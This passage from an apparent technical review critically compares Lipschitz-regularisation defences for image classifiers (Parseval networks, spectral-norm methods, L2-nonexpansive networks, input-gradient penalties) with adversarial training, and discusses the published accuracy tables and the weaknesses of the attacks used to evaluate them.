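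How close the weights end up to orthonormal depends on the balance between the classification gradients and the pull towards orthonormality. Cisse and colleagues found that the singular values of a fully connected CIFAR-10 network were tightly concentrated around 1. In MNIST experiments, Anil and colleagues found that Parseval training could leave the weights far from orthonormal, although it still had a useful regularising effect. They warn that early stopping makes this more likely, since the classification gradients may still be large.

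Small errors in the layers' singular values compound in a deep network. If 28 successive layers each have a largest singular value of 1.05, the product bound on their combined Lipschitz constant is 3.9. A margin certificate computed as if the constant were 1 would then be false.

The method also does not strictly constrain the whole network. Cisse and colleagues apply ordinary weight decay to the last layer, which limits its Lipschitz constant only loosely. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019), which later measured Parseval networks alongside PGD-trained and L2-nonexpansive ones, adds that the method ignores batch normalisation. Batch normalisation divides each channel by its standard deviation and multiplies it by a learned factor, so it can stretch differences by any amount. The paper also attributes the lack of a strict bound to the very small penalty weight.

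### Convolutions and residual sums

A convolution applies the same matrix to many overlapping patches of its input. With a 3 × 3 kernel, a pixel away from the edge appears in nine patches. Copying a vector nine times triples its Euclidean length, so the convolution can stretch differences between inputs threefold even if its matrix has orthonormal rows. Parseval networks compensate by dividing the layer's output by the corresponding factor, here 3.

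This correction is safe but can be too strong. For example, a kernel that only copies the central pixel has orthonormal rows and a true Lipschitz constant of 1. After the division, the layer shrinks every difference to a third of its size.

Residual networks need another change because they add a block's input to its output. If the block is 1-Lipschitz, the sum can have a Lipschitz constant of 2, so twelve such blocks in a row have a bound of 2¹², or 4,096. Cisse and colleagues replace the sum with a weighted average, which is 1-Lipschitz if the block is, because the learned weights are non-negative and add up to 1.

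### Penalising or rescaling the largest singular value

Orthogonality is stricter than a Lipschitz bound requires, since a layer's Lipschitz constant depends only on the largest singular value of its weight matrix. Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, penalise only that value, the spectral norm σ(W), by adding (λ/2) Σ σ(W)² to the loss, summed over the layers. They estimate it with one iteration of the power method per training step, starting from the previous step's estimate. The penalty shrinks each matrix only in the direction it stretches most. It always pulls the norm towards zero, and the classification loss determines where the norm settles.

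Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018), in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*, instead limit each layer's Lipschitz constant to λ. After every update they divide the layer's weights W by max(1, ‖W‖/λ), which leaves them unchanged unless their norm exceeds λ. A chain of d such layers has a Lipschitz constant of at most λᵈ. They limit batch normalisation in the same way. The method also works with the ℓ1 or ℓ∞ norm, for which they compute the layer constants exactly. For the ℓ2 norm they use the power method, which underestimates the spectral norm, so layers can slightly exceed the limit.

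Gouk and colleagues also criticise Yoshida and Miyato for flattening the convolution kernel into a matrix and penalising the norm of that matrix, which can differ greatly from the norm of the convolution. Parseval networks flatten the kernel too, but dividing by the patch factor keeps the bound valid.

Both groups wanted better accuracy on clean images. Yoshida and Miyato included single-step adversarial training among their baselines. On CIFAR-10, with batches of 64 images, their penalty gave 90.4% clean accuracy and adversarial training gave 88.4%. That comparison doesn't show which network was harder to attack.

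### The Parseval experiments

To measure robustness, Cisse and colleagues trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The CIFAR networks had 28 layers and were ten times the standard width. The ordinary networks used weight decay, batch normalisation and dropout, which switches off random units during training. One version of the Parseval networks used only the orthogonality penalty, while the full version also used averaging in the residual blocks.

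"Parseval Networks: Improving Robustness to Adversarial Examples" also trains each network adversarially on the two CIFAR datasets, replacing half of every batch with images perturbed in a single gradient step. The size of each perturbation is drawn from a truncated Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2, presumably in units of 1/255. The combined model is a Parseval network trained with these perturbed images.

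They attacked all the networks with FGSM and reported its strength as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels:

SNR = 20 log₁₀(‖x‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂)

A lower ratio means a stronger attack. At 50 dB the perturbation's Euclidean length is 0.3% of the image's, and at 33 dB it is 2.2%. FGSM changes every pixel value by the same amount, so the ratio can be converted to an approximate ℓ∞ budget. For a typical CIFAR-10 image, whose root-mean-square pixel value is about 0.53, the four strengths in the table correspond to about 0.4/255, 0.8/255, 1.4/255 and 3/255. If Cisse and colleagues calculated the ratio after normalising the images, the budgets are about half as large.

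| Dataset and training | Clean | 50 dB | 45 dB | 40 dB | 33 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 95.63% | 90.16% | 85.97% | 76.62% | 67.21% |
| CIFAR-10, orthogonality only | 95.82% | 91.85% | 88.56% | 78.79% | 61.38% |
| CIFAR-10, full Parseval | 96.28% | 93.03% | 90.40% | 81.76% | 69.10% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 95.49% | 91.17% | 88.90% | 86.75% | 84.87% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial + orthogonality | 95.59% | 92.31% | 90.00% | 87.02% | 85.23% |
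| CIFAR-10, adversarial + full Parseval | 96.08% | 92.51% | 90.05% | 86.89% | 84.53% |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 79.70% | 65.76% | 57.27% | 44.62% | 34.49% |
| CIFAR-100, orthogonality only | 81.07% | 70.33% | 63.78% | 49.97% | 32.99% |
| CIFAR-100, full Parseval | 80.72% | 72.43% | 66.41% | 55.41% | 41.19% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial | 79.23% | 67.06% | 62.53% | 56.71% | 51.78% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial + orthogonality | 80.34% | 69.27% | 62.93% | 53.21% | 52.60% |
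| CIFAR-100, adversarial + full Parseval | 80.19% | 73.41% | 67.16% | 58.86% | 39.56% |

Parseval networks were more accurate than adversarially trained ones under small perturbations, but less accurate under larger ones. On CIFAR-10, the full Parseval network was 1.9 points more accurate than the adversarially trained one at 50 dB, but 5 points less accurate at 40 dB and almost 16 points less at 33 dB. At 33 dB it was barely more accurate than an ordinarily trained network, and the version without averaging was less accurate than the ordinary network. On CIFAR-100, the ranking also reversed between 45 and 40 dB.

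Cisse and colleagues conclude that Parseval training already protects against small perturbations, so adversarial training helps only against larger ones. They call the combination effective against strong perturbations. The table supports this for the orthogonality-only version, which has the highest accuracy at 33 dB on both datasets. However, its lead over adversarial training alone is less than a point, and with 10,000 test images, sampling error alone is about 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on CIFAR-100. At 33 dB, the full combined model does no better than adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and is 12 points worse on CIFAR-100.

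The SVHN experiments included no adversarially trained baseline. The full Parseval network reached 88.47% accuracy at 33 dB, compared with 88.11% for the ordinary network, but its clean accuracy was slightly lower.

Cisse and colleagues also tested fully connected networks with four hidden layers of 2,048 units. On CIFAR-10, Parseval networks were about as robust as adversarially trained ones. On MNIST, networks trained with both methods were the most robust.

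The fully connected CIFAR-10 networks also differed in how widely their activations spread across dimensions. In the third hidden layer, capturing 99% of the variation in the activations required 82% of the dimensions in the Parseval network, 0.4% in the adversarially trained network and 0.5% in the network with weight decay alone. A wider spread of activations therefore does not explain why the adversarially trained network was more robust.

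The gain in clean accuracy seems to be real. *Laplacian Networks* (Lassance, Gripon and Ortega, 2018) reimplemented Parseval training for an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and also found higher clean accuracy over ten random seeds. Cisse and colleagues reported faster training too, and some later work uses the Parseval penalty only for that. For example, *Parseval Regularization for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) relaxes the Lipschitz constraint so that the network learns faster.

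### How much the FGSM results show

All of these accuracies come from FGSM, a single-step attack, so they are only upper bounds on robust accuracy. FGSM can badly overstate robustness, as it did for the FGSM-trained networks that Mądry and colleagues broke completely with PGD. The adversarially trained networks here could share that weakness, particularly because they were trained on much the same attack used to test them, and their large lead at 33 dB may shrink under PGD. Parseval training never uses FGSM images, so it has less opportunity to adapt to the attack, but its figures aren't necessarily reliable either.

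FGSM is more reliable at 50 and 45 dB, where the loss is closer to linear within the budget, so the Parseval network's lead there is more believable. However, the perturbations are tiny. At 50 dB, each pixel value changes by less than half a step on the 0–255 scale. Even the strongest attack in the table uses less than half of the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255.

The choice of norm put the Parseval networks at a disadvantage, because their penalty controls the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant, while FGSM produces the largest perturbation in ℓ2 norm that its ℓ∞ budget allows. Cisse and colleagues note that limiting the sum of absolute weights in each row would control the ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant, but they tested only the ℓ2 version.

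They report no certified accuracy either, so the experiments don't show how much of the robustness came from a smaller Lipschitz constant. The Parseval network's 96% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 suggests a loose constraint, since the networks that Chiron and colleagues held to a Lipschitz constant of 1 reached only 63%, though the architectures and losses differ.

Later summaries can make the evidence look stronger than it is. For Parseval networks, *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) lists FGSM as the only attack covered and gives 96.28% as the "best performance" on CIFAR-10, but that figure is the accuracy on clean images.

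Qian and Wegman (2018), in *L2-Nonexpansive Neural Networks*, made a broader criticism of earlier defences that limit a network's response to perturbations, including Parseval networks. They wrote that the reported robustness was often "under weak attacks or with low noise magnitude", and that none of these defences had matched adversarial training. The Parseval experiments used both weak attacks and low noise magnitudes. The comparison with adversarial training is less certain. Qian and Wegman call the Parseval results much weaker than those of Mądry and colleagues, but the Parseval and Mądry papers used different attacks and perturbation budgets, and Qian and Wegman could not obtain the Parseval networks to test them directly.

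## L2-nonexpansive networks compared with the Madry models

Qian and Wegman compared their Lipschitz-regularised networks, which they call L2-nonexpansive (1-Lipschitz in the ℓ2 norm), with the two adversarially trained networks that Mądry's group had released. They used the Mądry networks because they could not obtain the Parseval networks. They ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on every network, with an ℓ2 budget of 3 on MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. The Mądry networks were more accurate on both datasets when the attack ran for 100 iterations, but the nonexpansive networks were more accurate when it ran for 10,000.

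### Keeping margins large in a nonexpansive network

A Lipschitz constant of 1 limits the margins that a network can have. If two correctly classified images from different classes are a distance D apart, each class score can differ by at most D between them. From the first image to the second, the first class has to lose its lead and the second has to gain one, so the two margins add up to at most 2D. Any layer that brings the two images closer together lowers this limit, so Qian and Wegman looked for layers that preserve as much distance as possible.

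They begin with the weights. The square of a matrix's spectral norm is the largest eigenvalue of WᵀW, and also of WWᵀ. No eigenvalue of a matrix can exceed its largest absolute row sum, which gives the bound

b(W) = min( r(WᵀW), r(WWᵀ) ), where r(M) = maxᵢ Σⱼ |Mᵢⱼ|

Dividing W by √b(W) makes the layer nonexpansive. Early in training, "L2-Nonexpansive Neural Networks" penalises row sums above 1 instead, because this allows larger learning rates, and it switches to the exact division near convergence. For a convolution, it also divides by a patch factor, as Cisse and colleagues did.

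If W has orthonormal rows, WWᵀ is the identity and b(W) = 1, so Parseval layers are a special case. Other matrices are also allowed, but the bound can be loose for them. For a random 100 by 100 matrix, √b(W) is more than 50% above the true spectral norm, so after the division the layer shrinks every difference by at least a third.

This looseness seems to matter in practice. Li and colleagues used a version of the bound in their own CIFAR-10 networks and compared it with exactly orthogonal convolutions. In their larger architecture, certified accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255 was 43.40% with the bound and 58.26% with orthogonal convolutions. The larger architecture scored eight points higher than the smaller one with orthogonal convolutions but one point lower with the bound, as one would expect if the looseness compounds over layers. The test may be a little unfair, because the formula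 they print takes the larger of the two row sums, not the smaller.

Qian and Wegman next change the activation function. An ordinary ReLU maps −1 and −3 both to zero, which loses the distance between them. Their two-sided ReLU outputs both max(x, 0) and max(−x, 0), so it maps −1 to (0, 1) and −3 to (0, 3), which remain 2 apart. It can still shrink the distance between inputs with opposite signs. For example, 1 and −1 are 2 apart, but their outputs, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are only √2 apart.

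Max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window, has a similar weakness. If an edge in one image produces four values of 0.5 in a window, and another image has only zeros there, the windows are a distance of 1 apart but their maxima differ by only 0.5. Norm-pooling outputs the Euclidean length of the window instead, which preserves the full distance in this case. Norm-pooling never increases a distance, by the triangle inequality.

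Finally, each class score comes from its own nonexpansive network, and the ten networks share every layer except the last. Each score is then 1-Lipschitz, although the vector of all ten scores may not be. For a margin M, the certified radius is therefore M/2 instead of M/√2. Qian and Wegman accept the weaker formula because this design makes large margins easier to reach.

### The three-part loss

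The scores of a nonexpansive network vary over a narrow range, so the usual cross-entropy loss would treat even good predictions as unconfident. Qian and Wegman use a weighted sum of three terms:

L = Lₐ + γL_b + ωL_c

1. Lₐ is the cross-entropy after multiplying each class's score by its own trainable factor. It lets the network learn any feature that an ordinary network could learn, since the factors can undo the shrinking of the scores.
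2. L_b is the cross-entropy after multiplying all the scores by one common factor. A common factor does not change the predicted class, so this term corresponds directly to clean accuracy.
3. L_c rewards large margins. It is the average of log(1 − p)/z, where p is the correct class's softmax probability after multiplying all scores by a constant z.

If z is large and the network classifies an image correctly with margin M, then 1 − p is roughly e^(−zM), and the image contributes about −M to L_c. A misclassified image contributes almost nothing. Minimising L_c therefore raises the average margin of the images the network already classifies correctly. The Lipschitz bound prevents the network from raising this margin just by enlarging its scores.

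Qian and Wegman retrained the MNIST network with one component missing at a time to see what each one adds. The gap here is the average difference between the two highest scores, which equals the margin when the prediction is correct. The last column gives accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 3 under 1,000 attack iterations.

| MNIST network | Clean | Average gap | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 98.7% | 2.8 | 20.3% |
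| Without two-sided ReLU | 98.0% | 2.5 | 15.1% |
| Without norm-pooling | 98.8% | 1.3 | 9.9% |
| Without L_c | 99.2% | 2.2 | 8.9% |
| Without the weight bound | 99.4% | 68.3 | 0% |

Without the weight bound, the gap was 24 times as large and the network had no robustness. Among the constrained networks, the average gap indicates robustness only roughly. Dropping norm-pooling reduced the gap far more than dropping L_c did, yet the two resulting networks were about equally robust.

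Parseval networks lack L_c, norm-pooling and two-sided ReLU, so Qian and Wegman offer these results as a rough idea of how a Parseval network would have performed. The inference is plausible but indirect, since they never removed all three components together.

### Results by number of attack iterations

Besides the nonexpansive networks, Qian and Wegman trained versions that use adversarial images in Lₐ. They generated these images with the same kind of ℓ∞ attack that Mądry and colleagues had used for training. The MNIST results at an ℓ2 budget of 3 were:

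| Attack iterations | Ordinary | Nonexpansive | Nonexpansive + adversarial | Mądry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 99.1% | 98.7% | 98.2% | 98.5% |
| 100 | 70.2% | 77.6% | 75.6% | 91.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 20.3% | 24.4% | 51.5% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 20.1% | 24.4% | 16.0% |
| 100,000 | 0% | 20.1% | 24.4% | 9.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 0% | 20.1% | 24.4% | 7.6% |

Under attacks of 1,000 iterations, the Mądry network was 31 points more accurate than the nonexpansive one, but at a million iterations it was 12.5 points less accurate. Even an ordinary network kept 70.2% accuracy under 100 iterations, so attacks that short are a weak test of robustness.

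For example, the attack perturbed a test image of a 0 to make the Mądry network classify it as a 5. The smallest perturbation it found had an ℓ2 length of 4.4 after 1,000 iterations, which was outside the budget, and 2.1 after 10,000. For the nonexpansive network, the smallest perturbation found after a million iterations had length 3.5.

On CIFAR-10, at an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, the differences were much smaller:

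| Attack iterations | Ordinary | Nonexpansive | Nonexpansive + adversarial | Mądry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 95.0% | 79.2% | 77.2% | 87.1% |
| 100 | 0% | 10.2% | 20.8% | 13.9% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 10.1% | 20.4% | 9.4% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 10.1% | 20.4% | 9.0% |
| 10 runs of 1,000 | 0% | 10.1% | 20.4% | 8.7% |

Under attack, the nonexpansive network was 1.4 points more accurate than the Madry network, but its clean accuracy was 7.9 points lower. Lipschitz regularisation alone therefore came close to a tie with adversarial training, at an attack budget where both networks misclassify about nine images in ten. The nonexpansive network trained with adversarial examples had more than twice the Madry network's accuracy under attack, but its clean accuracy was almost ten points lower than the Madry network's.

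On MNIST, adversarial training improved little on what changing the loss weight ω could achieve. Qian and Wegman varied ω without adversarial training and obtained one network with 98.4% clean and 22.6% attacked accuracy, and another with 97.9% and 24.7%. The adversarially trained network had 98.2% clean and 24.4% attacked accuracy, and the latter is only about one percentage point higher than linear interpolation between the other two networks would give.

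"L2-Nonexpansive Neural Networks" also suggests recovering clean accuracy by passing images to an ordinary classifier when the nonexpansive network's gap is small. On CIFAR-10, delegating 25% of the images raised clean accuracy to 89.4%. The paper predicts a moderate loss of robustness, because an attacker could succeed by lowering the gap below the threshold and fooling the ordinary network, without reversing the nonexpansive network's prediction.

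### Whether the guarantee explains the plateau

Qian and Wegman attribute the constant accuracy of their networks to the margin certificate. They argue that adversarial training only makes adversarial examples harder to find, so the defence weakens as the attacker searches longer, whereas a guaranteed minimum distance holds regardless. A guarantee would keep accuracy constant, but only against perturbations within the guaranteed radius.

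The tested budgets are mostly far outside that radius. The MNIST network's average gap of 2.8 guarantees a radius of 1.4, less than half the budget of 3. An image needs a gap above 6 to be guaranteed safe at 3. Li and colleagues downloaded the networks and calculated certified accuracies at smaller budgets. On MNIST they could certify only 42.13% of images at 1.58, so the share at 3 must be lower.

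This explanation fails on CIFAR-10, because the guarantee cannot cover all of the images that survived the attack and probably covers very few. An image needs a gap of at least 3 to be guaranteed safe at 1.5, but the average gap is 0.34, which guarantees a radius of 0.17. Li and colleagues certified 44.46% of images at 36/255, so those images have gaps above 0.28. If the 10.1% of images that survived the attack all had gaps of at least 3, and the other 34.4% that were certified had gaps of only 0.28, the average would be at least 0.40, which is more than the actual 0.34.

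Adding adversarial training is a further test, because it moved the two measures in opposite directions:

| Network | Certified, smaller budget | Under attack, larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, nonexpansive | 42.13% at 1.58 | 20.1% at 3 |
| MNIST, with adversarial training | 27.59% at 1.58 | 24.4% at 3 |
| CIFAR-10, nonexpansive | 44.46% at 0.14 | 10.1% at 1.5 |
| CIFAR-10, with adversarial training | 31.41% at 0.14 | 20.4% at 1.5 |

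The networks with the smaller certified share did better under attack, which suggests that the certificate is not the source of the robustness. Qian and Wegman hypothesise that adversarial training produces the improvement by lowering the local Lipschitz constant around the images, which enlarges the true safe radius without changing the global bound. In support, they measured the average norm of the Jacobian, the matrix of the scores' gradients, on 1,000 MNIST test images. It was 1.05 for the nonexpansive network and 0.83 with adversarial training.

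These norms account for part of the difference between the certificate and the attack results. With a Jacobian norm of 1.05, the margin can fall at a rate of at most 1.05 × √2, or about 1.5, instead of the 2 that the certificate assumes. If that held all the way to the decision boundary, a gap of 2.8 would give a radius of about 1.9, which is more than the certified 1.4 but well short of 3.

The gap still helps rank images by robustness. When Qian and Wegman sorted the MNIST test images by gap, 95% of the tenth with the largest gaps survived the attack, as did 67% of the next tenth. Those two groups account for about 16 of the 20.1 percentage points of robust accuracy.

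A plateau in accuracy shows only that this attack has stopped finding new adversarial examples. The Mądry network on CIFAR-10 has no certificate, yet its accuracy also nearly levelled off after 1,000 iterations. Only the slow decline in accuracy of the Mądry network on MNIST needs explaining.

### Why the Mądry MNIST network's accuracy fell so slowly

In an appendix, Qian and Wegman call the slow decline "an artifact of the attacker". The Carlini–Wagner attack needs many iterations to make progress where the gradients are close to zero. They accept that a better attack might quickly reduce the accuracy to 7.6%.

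Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, traced the weak gradients to the thresholds in the network's first layer. An ℓ2 attack can push black pixels past these thresholds, but it has no gradient to follow until the pixels cross them. They plotted the loss around two images and found that it rose in sharp steps.

In one study, researchers trained their own MNIST networks and attacked them on 1,000 test images with an ℓ2 budget of 2. The network adversarially trained against ℓ∞ perturbations kept 78.4% accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack but only 14.0% under the Boundary Attack, which needs no gradients. Its accuracy was 11.3% when an image counted as robust only if every ℓ2 attack on it failed, compared with 8.5% for an ordinary network.

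This degree of overestimation is unusual. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) compared several ℓ2 attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. Relative to the best attack, the Carlini–Wagner attack overstated robust accuracy by 65.4 points on the ℓ∞-trained MNIST network, but by at most 8.8 points on the others. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) also found its largest difference from PGD, over 22 points, on an ℓ∞-trained MNIST network.

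Qian and Wegman therefore needed large attack budgets to expose the Mądry network's weakness, and their final accuracy figure of 7.6% is believable. But the drop from 91.7% reflects gradient masking in one network under attacks in a norm it was not trained for, so it does not show that adversarial training in general fails against longer attacks.

### The mismatch of norms

The Mądry networks were trained only against ℓ∞ perturbations, but Qian and Wegman compared them with the nonexpansive networks under ℓ2 budgets, the norm in which the nonexpansive networks have their Lipschitz bound. They explain in a footnote that the only ℓ2-trained networks they knew of were those in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), whose reported ℓ2 robustness was weaker than what Mądry and colleagues had reported for their ℓ∞-trained networks. They therefore chose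 the Mądry networks, which seemed to be the most robust available.

On MNIST, that judgement relied on the inflated ℓ2 figures that Mądry and colleagues had obtained with PGD. Tsipras and colleagues reported robust accuracies of 88.59% at an ℓ2 budget of 1.5 and 63.73% at 2.5, for networks trained at those budgets. These results look far stronger than the Mądry network's 7.6% at 3.

Tsipras and colleagues also used a weak attack. It left an ordinary MNIST network with 46.36% accuracy at a budget of 2.5, whereas Tramèr and Boneh reduced one to 8.5% at a smaller budget of 2. The figures from Tsipras and colleagues suggest that ℓ2 training was the better baseline, but they don't establish how good it was.

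In the ℓ∞ norm, the Madry network has the advantage on MNIST instead. At a budget of 0.3, the nonexpansive network kept 7.0% accuracy under 1,000 attack iterations, or 44.0% when adversarial training was added. The Madry network kept about 88% under much stronger attacks. On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/256, the nonexpansive network kept 32.3%, or 42.5% with adversarial training. Qian and Wegman consider 42.5% on par with the Madry network, which kept 44.04% when it was later tested with AutoAttack.

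### Adversarial training in the ℓ2 norm

A fairer opponent would train on ℓ2 perturbations, but the Carlini–Wagner attack is far too slow to run on every training batch. Rony and colleagues designed a faster one, called Decoupled Direction and Norm. It avoids the search for the constant c by adjusting the length of the perturbation directly:

1. Move the perturbation a set distance along the gradient of the loss.
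2. Reduce the permitted length by 5% if the current image already fools the network, or increase it by 5% if not.
3. Rescale the perturbation to this length and clip the pixel values to the range 0–1.

The attack repeats these steps and keeps the shortest successful perturbation. On an ordinary MNIST network, 100 steps produced perturbations with an average length within 5% of those from the Carlini–Wagner attack, which used about 54,000 gradient computations.

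Rony and colleagues then trained networks on the perturbed images, limiting the ℓ2 norm of each perturbation to 2.4 on MNIST and 1 on CIFAR-10. Their method uses the nearest adversarial example the attack can find, whereas PGD training uses the one with the highest loss. They compared their networks with the Madry models under three gradient attacks, keeping the smallest successful perturbation for each image.

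| Network | Clean | Smaller ℓ2 budget | Larger ℓ2 budget | Median distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Mądry | 98.53% | 67.3% at 1.5 | 38.6% at 2 | 1.83 |
| MNIST, ℓ2-trained | 99.01% | 87.2% at 1.5 | 74.8% at 2 | 2.55 |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry | 87.3% | 56.1% at 0.5 | 24.4% at 1 | 0.58 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2-trained | 89.0% | 67.6% at 0.5 | 39.9% at 1 | 0.82 |

The ℓ2-trained networks were more accurate in every column, including on clean images. The Mądry network's MNIST figures are too high because all three attacks use gradients, so the advantage of ℓ2 training there is larger than the table shows. The ℓ2-trained network's figures look more reliable. Tramèr and Boneh also trained an MNIST network against ℓ2 attacks, and it kept 71.8% accuracy at a budget of 2 under all their attacks together. Gradient attacks were the strongest against it, and it showed no sign of the gradient masking they had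 found in the ℓ∞-trained network.

In the closest comparison on MNIST, the ℓ2-trained network and Qian and Wegman's nonexpansive network are almost tied. Li and colleagues attacked the nonexpansive network at a budget of 1.58, and it kept 86.86% accuracy under PGD and 85.83% under FGSM. Their PGD was probably not at full strength, because a one-step attack like FGSM should not beat it. Linear interpolation between the ℓ2-trained network's results at 1.5 and 2 gives about 85% at 1.58. At the original budget of 3, the nonexpansive network kept 20.1%. The ℓ2-trained network's median distance of 2.55 implies only that it keeps less than half at that budget, so it is unclear which network is better there.

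On CIFAR-10, the ℓ2-trained network has clearly higher clean accuracy, at 89.0% against 79.2%. Its robustness at a budget of 1.5 is harder to judge. The Mądry network's accuracy fell from 24.4% at a budget of 1 in Rony and colleagues' tests to about 9% at 1.5 in Qian and Wegman's. If the ℓ2-trained network's accuracy fell in the same proportion, it would be about 14% at 1.5. This is a rough estimate from two different sets of attacks, but it would put ℓ2 adversarial training above the plain nonexpansive network's 10.1% and below the 20.4% of the network that combines both methods.

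## Input-gradient penalties compared with adversarial training on CIFAR-10

Parseval and nonexpansive networks limit how much each layer can stretch differences between any two inputs. A looser form of Lipschitz regularisation adds a soft penalty on the input gradient, which is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. The penalty applies only at the training images and leaves the network's slope elsewhere unconstrained. For very small perturbation budgets, this method is almost the same as adversarial training.

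### From the worst-case loss to a gradient penalty

Write J(x) for the loss at image x. Its Taylor expansion is

J(x + δ) = J(x) + ∇J(x)·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + …

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. If the budget ε is small enough, only the linear term matters, and the worst loss within the budget is

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + ε · D(∇J(x))

Here D(g) is the dual norm of g, defined as the largest value of g·v over all v with ‖v‖ ≤ 1. It depends on the norm that limits the attacker:

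1. In the ℓ2 norm, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives g·δ ≤ ‖g‖₂‖δ‖₂, with equality when δ points along g. The dual norm is therefore the ℓ2 norm itself, and the worst perturbation is ε · g/‖g‖₂.
2. In the ℓ∞ norm, the attacker can change every pixel value by ε independently. Changing value i by ε · sign(gᵢ) adds ε|gᵢ| to the loss, so the total increase is ε Σ|gᵢ|. The dual norm is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute entries, and the worst perturbation is the FGSM one.

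To first order, ℓ2 adversarial training penalises the ℓ2 norm of the input gradient, and ℓ∞ adversarial training penalises its ℓ1 norm. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi, 2018) uses this result to interpret adversarial training as a form of regularisation.

Training with a gradient penalty normally needs a second pass of backpropagation, because the optimiser has to differentiate the gradient norm with respect to the weights. Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018), in *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust*, replace the norm with a finite difference, (J(x + hd) − J(x))/h, where d is the attack direction and h = 0.001. The penalised loss becomes

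J(x) + (ε/h) · (J(x + hd) − J(x))

With h = ε, this simplifies to J(x + εd), the loss used in one-step adversarial training. A gradient penalty is the same method, except that it takes a much shorter step and scales the resulting change in loss up to the full budget ε.

### When curvature breaks the approximation

The second-order term can increase the loss by as much as ½‖H‖·‖δ‖₂², where ‖H‖ is the spectral norm of the Hessian. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows ‖δ‖₂² to reach about 3, compared with 0.25 for an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The linear approximation is therefore much less reliable at the usual ℓ∞ budget.

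Part of the curvature comes from the cross-entropy loss, even where the scores are exactly linear. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *On Connections between Regularizations for Improving DNN Robustness*, worked this out for two classes. Let p be the probability that the network gives the correct class, and ν the length of the gradient of the difference between the two scores. Then

‖∇J‖₂ = (1 − p)ν and ‖H‖ = p(1 − p)ν²

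A confident network therefore has a small loss gradient even if its scores are very steep. Suppose p = 0.999 and ν = 100. The gradient norm is 0.1, and the loss has to rise from 0.001 to about 0.693 before the prediction changes, so the linear approximation puts the decision boundary at a distance of 6.9. But the correct class leads by ln 999, or about 6.9, and this lead can fall by 100 per unit of distance, so the boundary is only 0.069 away. Guo and colleagues describe their second-order formula as a formal guarantee for such networks, but in this example it gives a distance of 0.36, about five times too far.

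Doubling all the scores in this example would not move the boundary, but it would make the loss gradient about 500 times smaller. On a misclassified image, doubling the scores makes the gradient larger, so the penalty restrains the scores while the network still misclassifies some training images. Once the network fits nearly every training image, this restraint largely disappears.

The network itself also adds curvature. The scores of a ReLU network are linear within each region of inputs that activate the same units, but the slope can change abruptly at the edge of a region. A gradient penalty can therefore fail in the same way as FGSM training, because it also uses only one direction from each image.

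### Penalising the average and the maximum gradient

Finlay and colleagues tested penalties on the average and the maximum gradient norm in each batch of 128 images. They implemented the average penalty as one-step adversarial training with an ℓ2 perturbation of 0.01. They gave the maximum penalty a weight of 0.1 and called it Lipschitz regularisation, because the largest gradient norm over all inputs is the Lipschitz constant of the loss. They did not tune the perturbation size or the weight.

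Some of their networks also have a squashing layer before the final softmax. It normalises each score s and replaces it with t · tanh(s/t), where t is a learned number, so the result lies between −t and t.

The table gives error rates on CIFAR-10 for their best architecture, a 34-layer residual network with parallel branches in each block. The attacks were ℓ2 and ℓ∞ versions of PGD.

| Training | Clean | ℓ2, 0.1 | ℓ2, 1.5 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | Median ℓ2 distance |
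|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.07% | 53.98% | 100% | 100% | 0.09 |
| Maximum penalty | 4.28% | 19.13% | 100% | 99.96% | 0.21 |
| One-step adversarial | 3.58% | 13.54% | 99.92% | 98.34% | 0.30 |
| Both | 4.13% | 12.52% | 99.89% | 98.10% | 0.31 |
| Ordinary, squashed | 4.05% | 23.97% | 87.75% | 73.33% | 0.34 |
| Maximum penalty, squashed | 4.18% | 19.64% | 78.42% | 72.46% | 0.33 |
| One-step adversarial, squashed | 3.80% | 12.71% | 87.19% | 62.44% | 0.61 |
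| Both, squashed | 4.08% | 12.12% | 78.59% | 63.82% | 0.56 |

Finlay and colleagues' best error at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is 62.4%, which they compare with 54.2% for the wide network that Mądry and colleagues trained with seven PGD steps. They expect that training with several steps would narrow the gap. At an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, their errors are 78.42% without adversarial training and 78.59% with it, compared with 89.9% and 79.6% for Qian and Wegman's nonexpansive networks. The gradient penalty therefore appears to be 11 points better without adversarial training and one point better with it.

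Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi withdrew a later version of this paper, so these figures need support from other sources before readers can rely on them heavily. The figures themselves also have several problems.

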